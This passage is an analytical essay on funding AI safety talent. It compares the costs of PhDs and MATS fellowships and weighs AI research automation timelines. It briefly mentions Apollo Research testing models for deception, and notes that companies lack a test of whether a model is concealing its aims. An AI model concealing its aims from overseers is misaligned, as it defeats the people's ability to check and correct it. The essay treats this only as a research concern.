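However, careers seldom have a single cause. Marius Hobbhahn was doing a PhD in machine learning when he won a small grant to work on safety. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS, but he also credits the grant, the people who encouraged him and the donors who funded its start. If each of these contributors counts Apollo as their own achievement, adding up their results will count it several times.

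### What a researcher costs

As with the education fellows, the cost per retained researcher is the cost of a place divided by the share of people who finish and then stay in the field.

Suppose a doctoral place costs $250,000 over five years, plus tuition, close to what the Buterin fellowship offered. If 80% of students finish and half of the graduates stay in the field (both assumptions), the cost per retained researcher is $250,000 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or $625,000, plus tuition. That includes tuition for students who drop out or leave the field, so tuition of $100,000 per place would add $250,000 per retained researcher.

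Kidd puts the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. Assuming 95% of fellows finish, and if 80% of those stay, each retained researcher costs about $54,000.

This figure is probably too low, because it is the cost of adding one more fellow to a programme that already has staff and offices. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures. Divided among 200 fellows a year, that is about $104,000 each, although MATS may have kept some of the money for later. The terms have also become more generous. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow $6,400 a month to live on and up to $16,000 a month for computing. That adds up to as much as $62,000 over 12 weeks, not counting housing, meals and staff.

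The table uses both the cost of an added fellow and the average cost, and leaves out doctoral tuition.

| | Doctoral place | MATS, added fellow | MATS, average fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per place | $250,000 | $40,800 | $104,000 |
| Cost per retained researcher | $625,000 | $54,000 | $137,000 |
| If half would have entered the field anyway | $1.25 million | $107,000 | $274,000 |
| If 80% would have entered anyway | $3.1 million | $268,000 | $684,000 |
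| Assumed share of added researchers who become supervisors | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Cost per added supervisor, if half would have entered anyway | $5 million | $2.1 million | $5.5 million |

MATS adds a researcher for much less money than a doctorate does. At its average cost, it would lose this advantage only if about 80% of its fellows, but none of the doctoral students, would have entered the field anyway. The costs of adding a supervisor are much closer, and the comparison depends on the assumed shares of added researchers who go on to supervise (5% and 25%), which nobody has measured. If only 2% of the researchers MATS adds go on to supervise, a doctorate is the cheaper way to add a supervisor, even using the lower of the two MATS cost estimates.

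The comparison also treats a person with a few months of training as equal to one with five years. Some fellows arrive with a doctorate that somebody else paid for, and others start one later, so the funders of the fellowship and the doctorate could both count the same researcher. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends a PhD to people who finish programmes like MATS without a clear next step, and Pivotal, a similar fellowship, says some of its alumni went on to doctorates at Oxford and Stanford.

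A doctorate costs less per year of research than a short fellowship. The doctorate costs $50,000 a year plus tuition, while a 12-week fellowship costs $40,800, equivalent to about $177,000 a year.

To find out how many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway, MATS could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first on the waiting list. With so many mentors, it would have enough pairs within a few years to detect a moderate effect.

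### Graduating in 2032

A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish around 2031 or 2032. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the research.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about this in 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI learned to solve hard mathematical problems. He thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because a company can test whether a new training method works without a deep theory of why. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

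Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects advanced AI to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves very quickly with a fixed supply of computing power and data.

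To see what these dates mean for a funder, suppose human researchers stop being useful in a particular year. One person takes a research job in 2028 after a short fellowship, and another takes one in 2032 after a doctorate.

| Human research stops being useful in | Years of work after the fellowship | Years of work after the doctorate | How much better the second person's yearly work must be |
|---|---|---|---|
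| 2030 | 2 | 0 | No improvement is enough |
| 2034 | 6 | 2 | 3 times |
| 2040 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| 2050 | 22 | 18 | 1.2 times |

If Patel is right, a doctoral student will graduate too late. On Erdil's median date, a doctorate is worthwhile if it makes the student's research at least 50% more valuable. One defender of doctorates thought a threefold improvement was plausible, because a few people produce most of the valuable research in any field. Nobody has measured this for AI safety.

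Even 2040 leaves little time for a field to grow by training its own supervisors. If a graduate of 2032 needs five years of experience before supervising anyone, that person's first doctoral student would start in 2037 and finish in 2042. A funder who accepts Erdil's median should therefore value new doctorates mainly for the graduates' own research. (Erdil's forecast also implies about an even chance that full automation comes later than 2040, in which case the second generation would matter too.)

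### Research done before graduation

The table leaves out everything a doctoral student does before 2032. They spend most of a PhD on research, and Stuen and colleagues found that doctoral students contributed significantly to the output of American science departments. Suppose a year of doctoral research is worth half a year in a research job. The improvement needed then falls from 1.5 times to about 1.2 times if human research matters until 2040, and from 3 times to 1.75 times if it matters until 2034. If human research stops mattering in 2030, the student will still have done three years of research, worth 1.5 years in a job, compared with 2 for the former fellow.

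A doctoral student can contribute to AI safety by 2030 only if they study it from the beginning. Someone who first spends three years building skills in another subject would have contributed nothing to the field by then. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that personal fit usually matters more than forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, except when it is expected very soon. Powerful AI is most likely to arrive soon if developers can build it by improving today's largest models, which are harder to study at a university.

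*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that a doctorate commits people for three to seven years, but some students leave early when something more urgent comes up, as Hobbhahn did. For them, the first years serve as a long fellowship, and the funder may not have to pay for the rest.

Short timelines could also reduce the value of short programmes. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader guessed that half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. The author replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work in less than a year. Others pointed out that the field also needs people for policy and communication, where the reader's worry applies much less.

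### Automation and experienced judgement

The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers already got more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they could spot and fix badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted what the tools produced, and somebody later had to rewrite it. Employers increasingly wanted people who could choose a promising question, judge how large a project should be and notice when a result was wrong.

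Gleave argues for doctorates because they teach this kind of judgement. A fellow who spends three months on a project their mentor proposed gets less practice at it, although a year's extension may give a good deal more. If employers are right about automation, longer training becomes more valuable relative to short training. However, their evidence is about people who are already experienced. Students who start in 2027 would reach that level in the early 2030s, when AI may have better judgement too.

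Patel doubts that AI systems' lack of deep judgement will hold back AI research for long, since they have solved famous mathematical problems without being able to ask profound questions. This argument is more convincing for research that makes AI more capable than for research that makes it safe. A company can measure whether a new method speeds up training, but it has no comparable test of whether a model is concealing its aims. People who can tell when evidence of safety is weak may therefore remain useful for longer than people who can improve a training method.

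Employers who stop hiring juniors will still want senior researchers later, and will mostly depend on others to train them. Doctoral funding pays beginners for several years while they learn to judge results, partly by doing tasks a machine could do faster. How much governments and foundations should spend on this funding depends on how long experienced researchers will remain better than AI.
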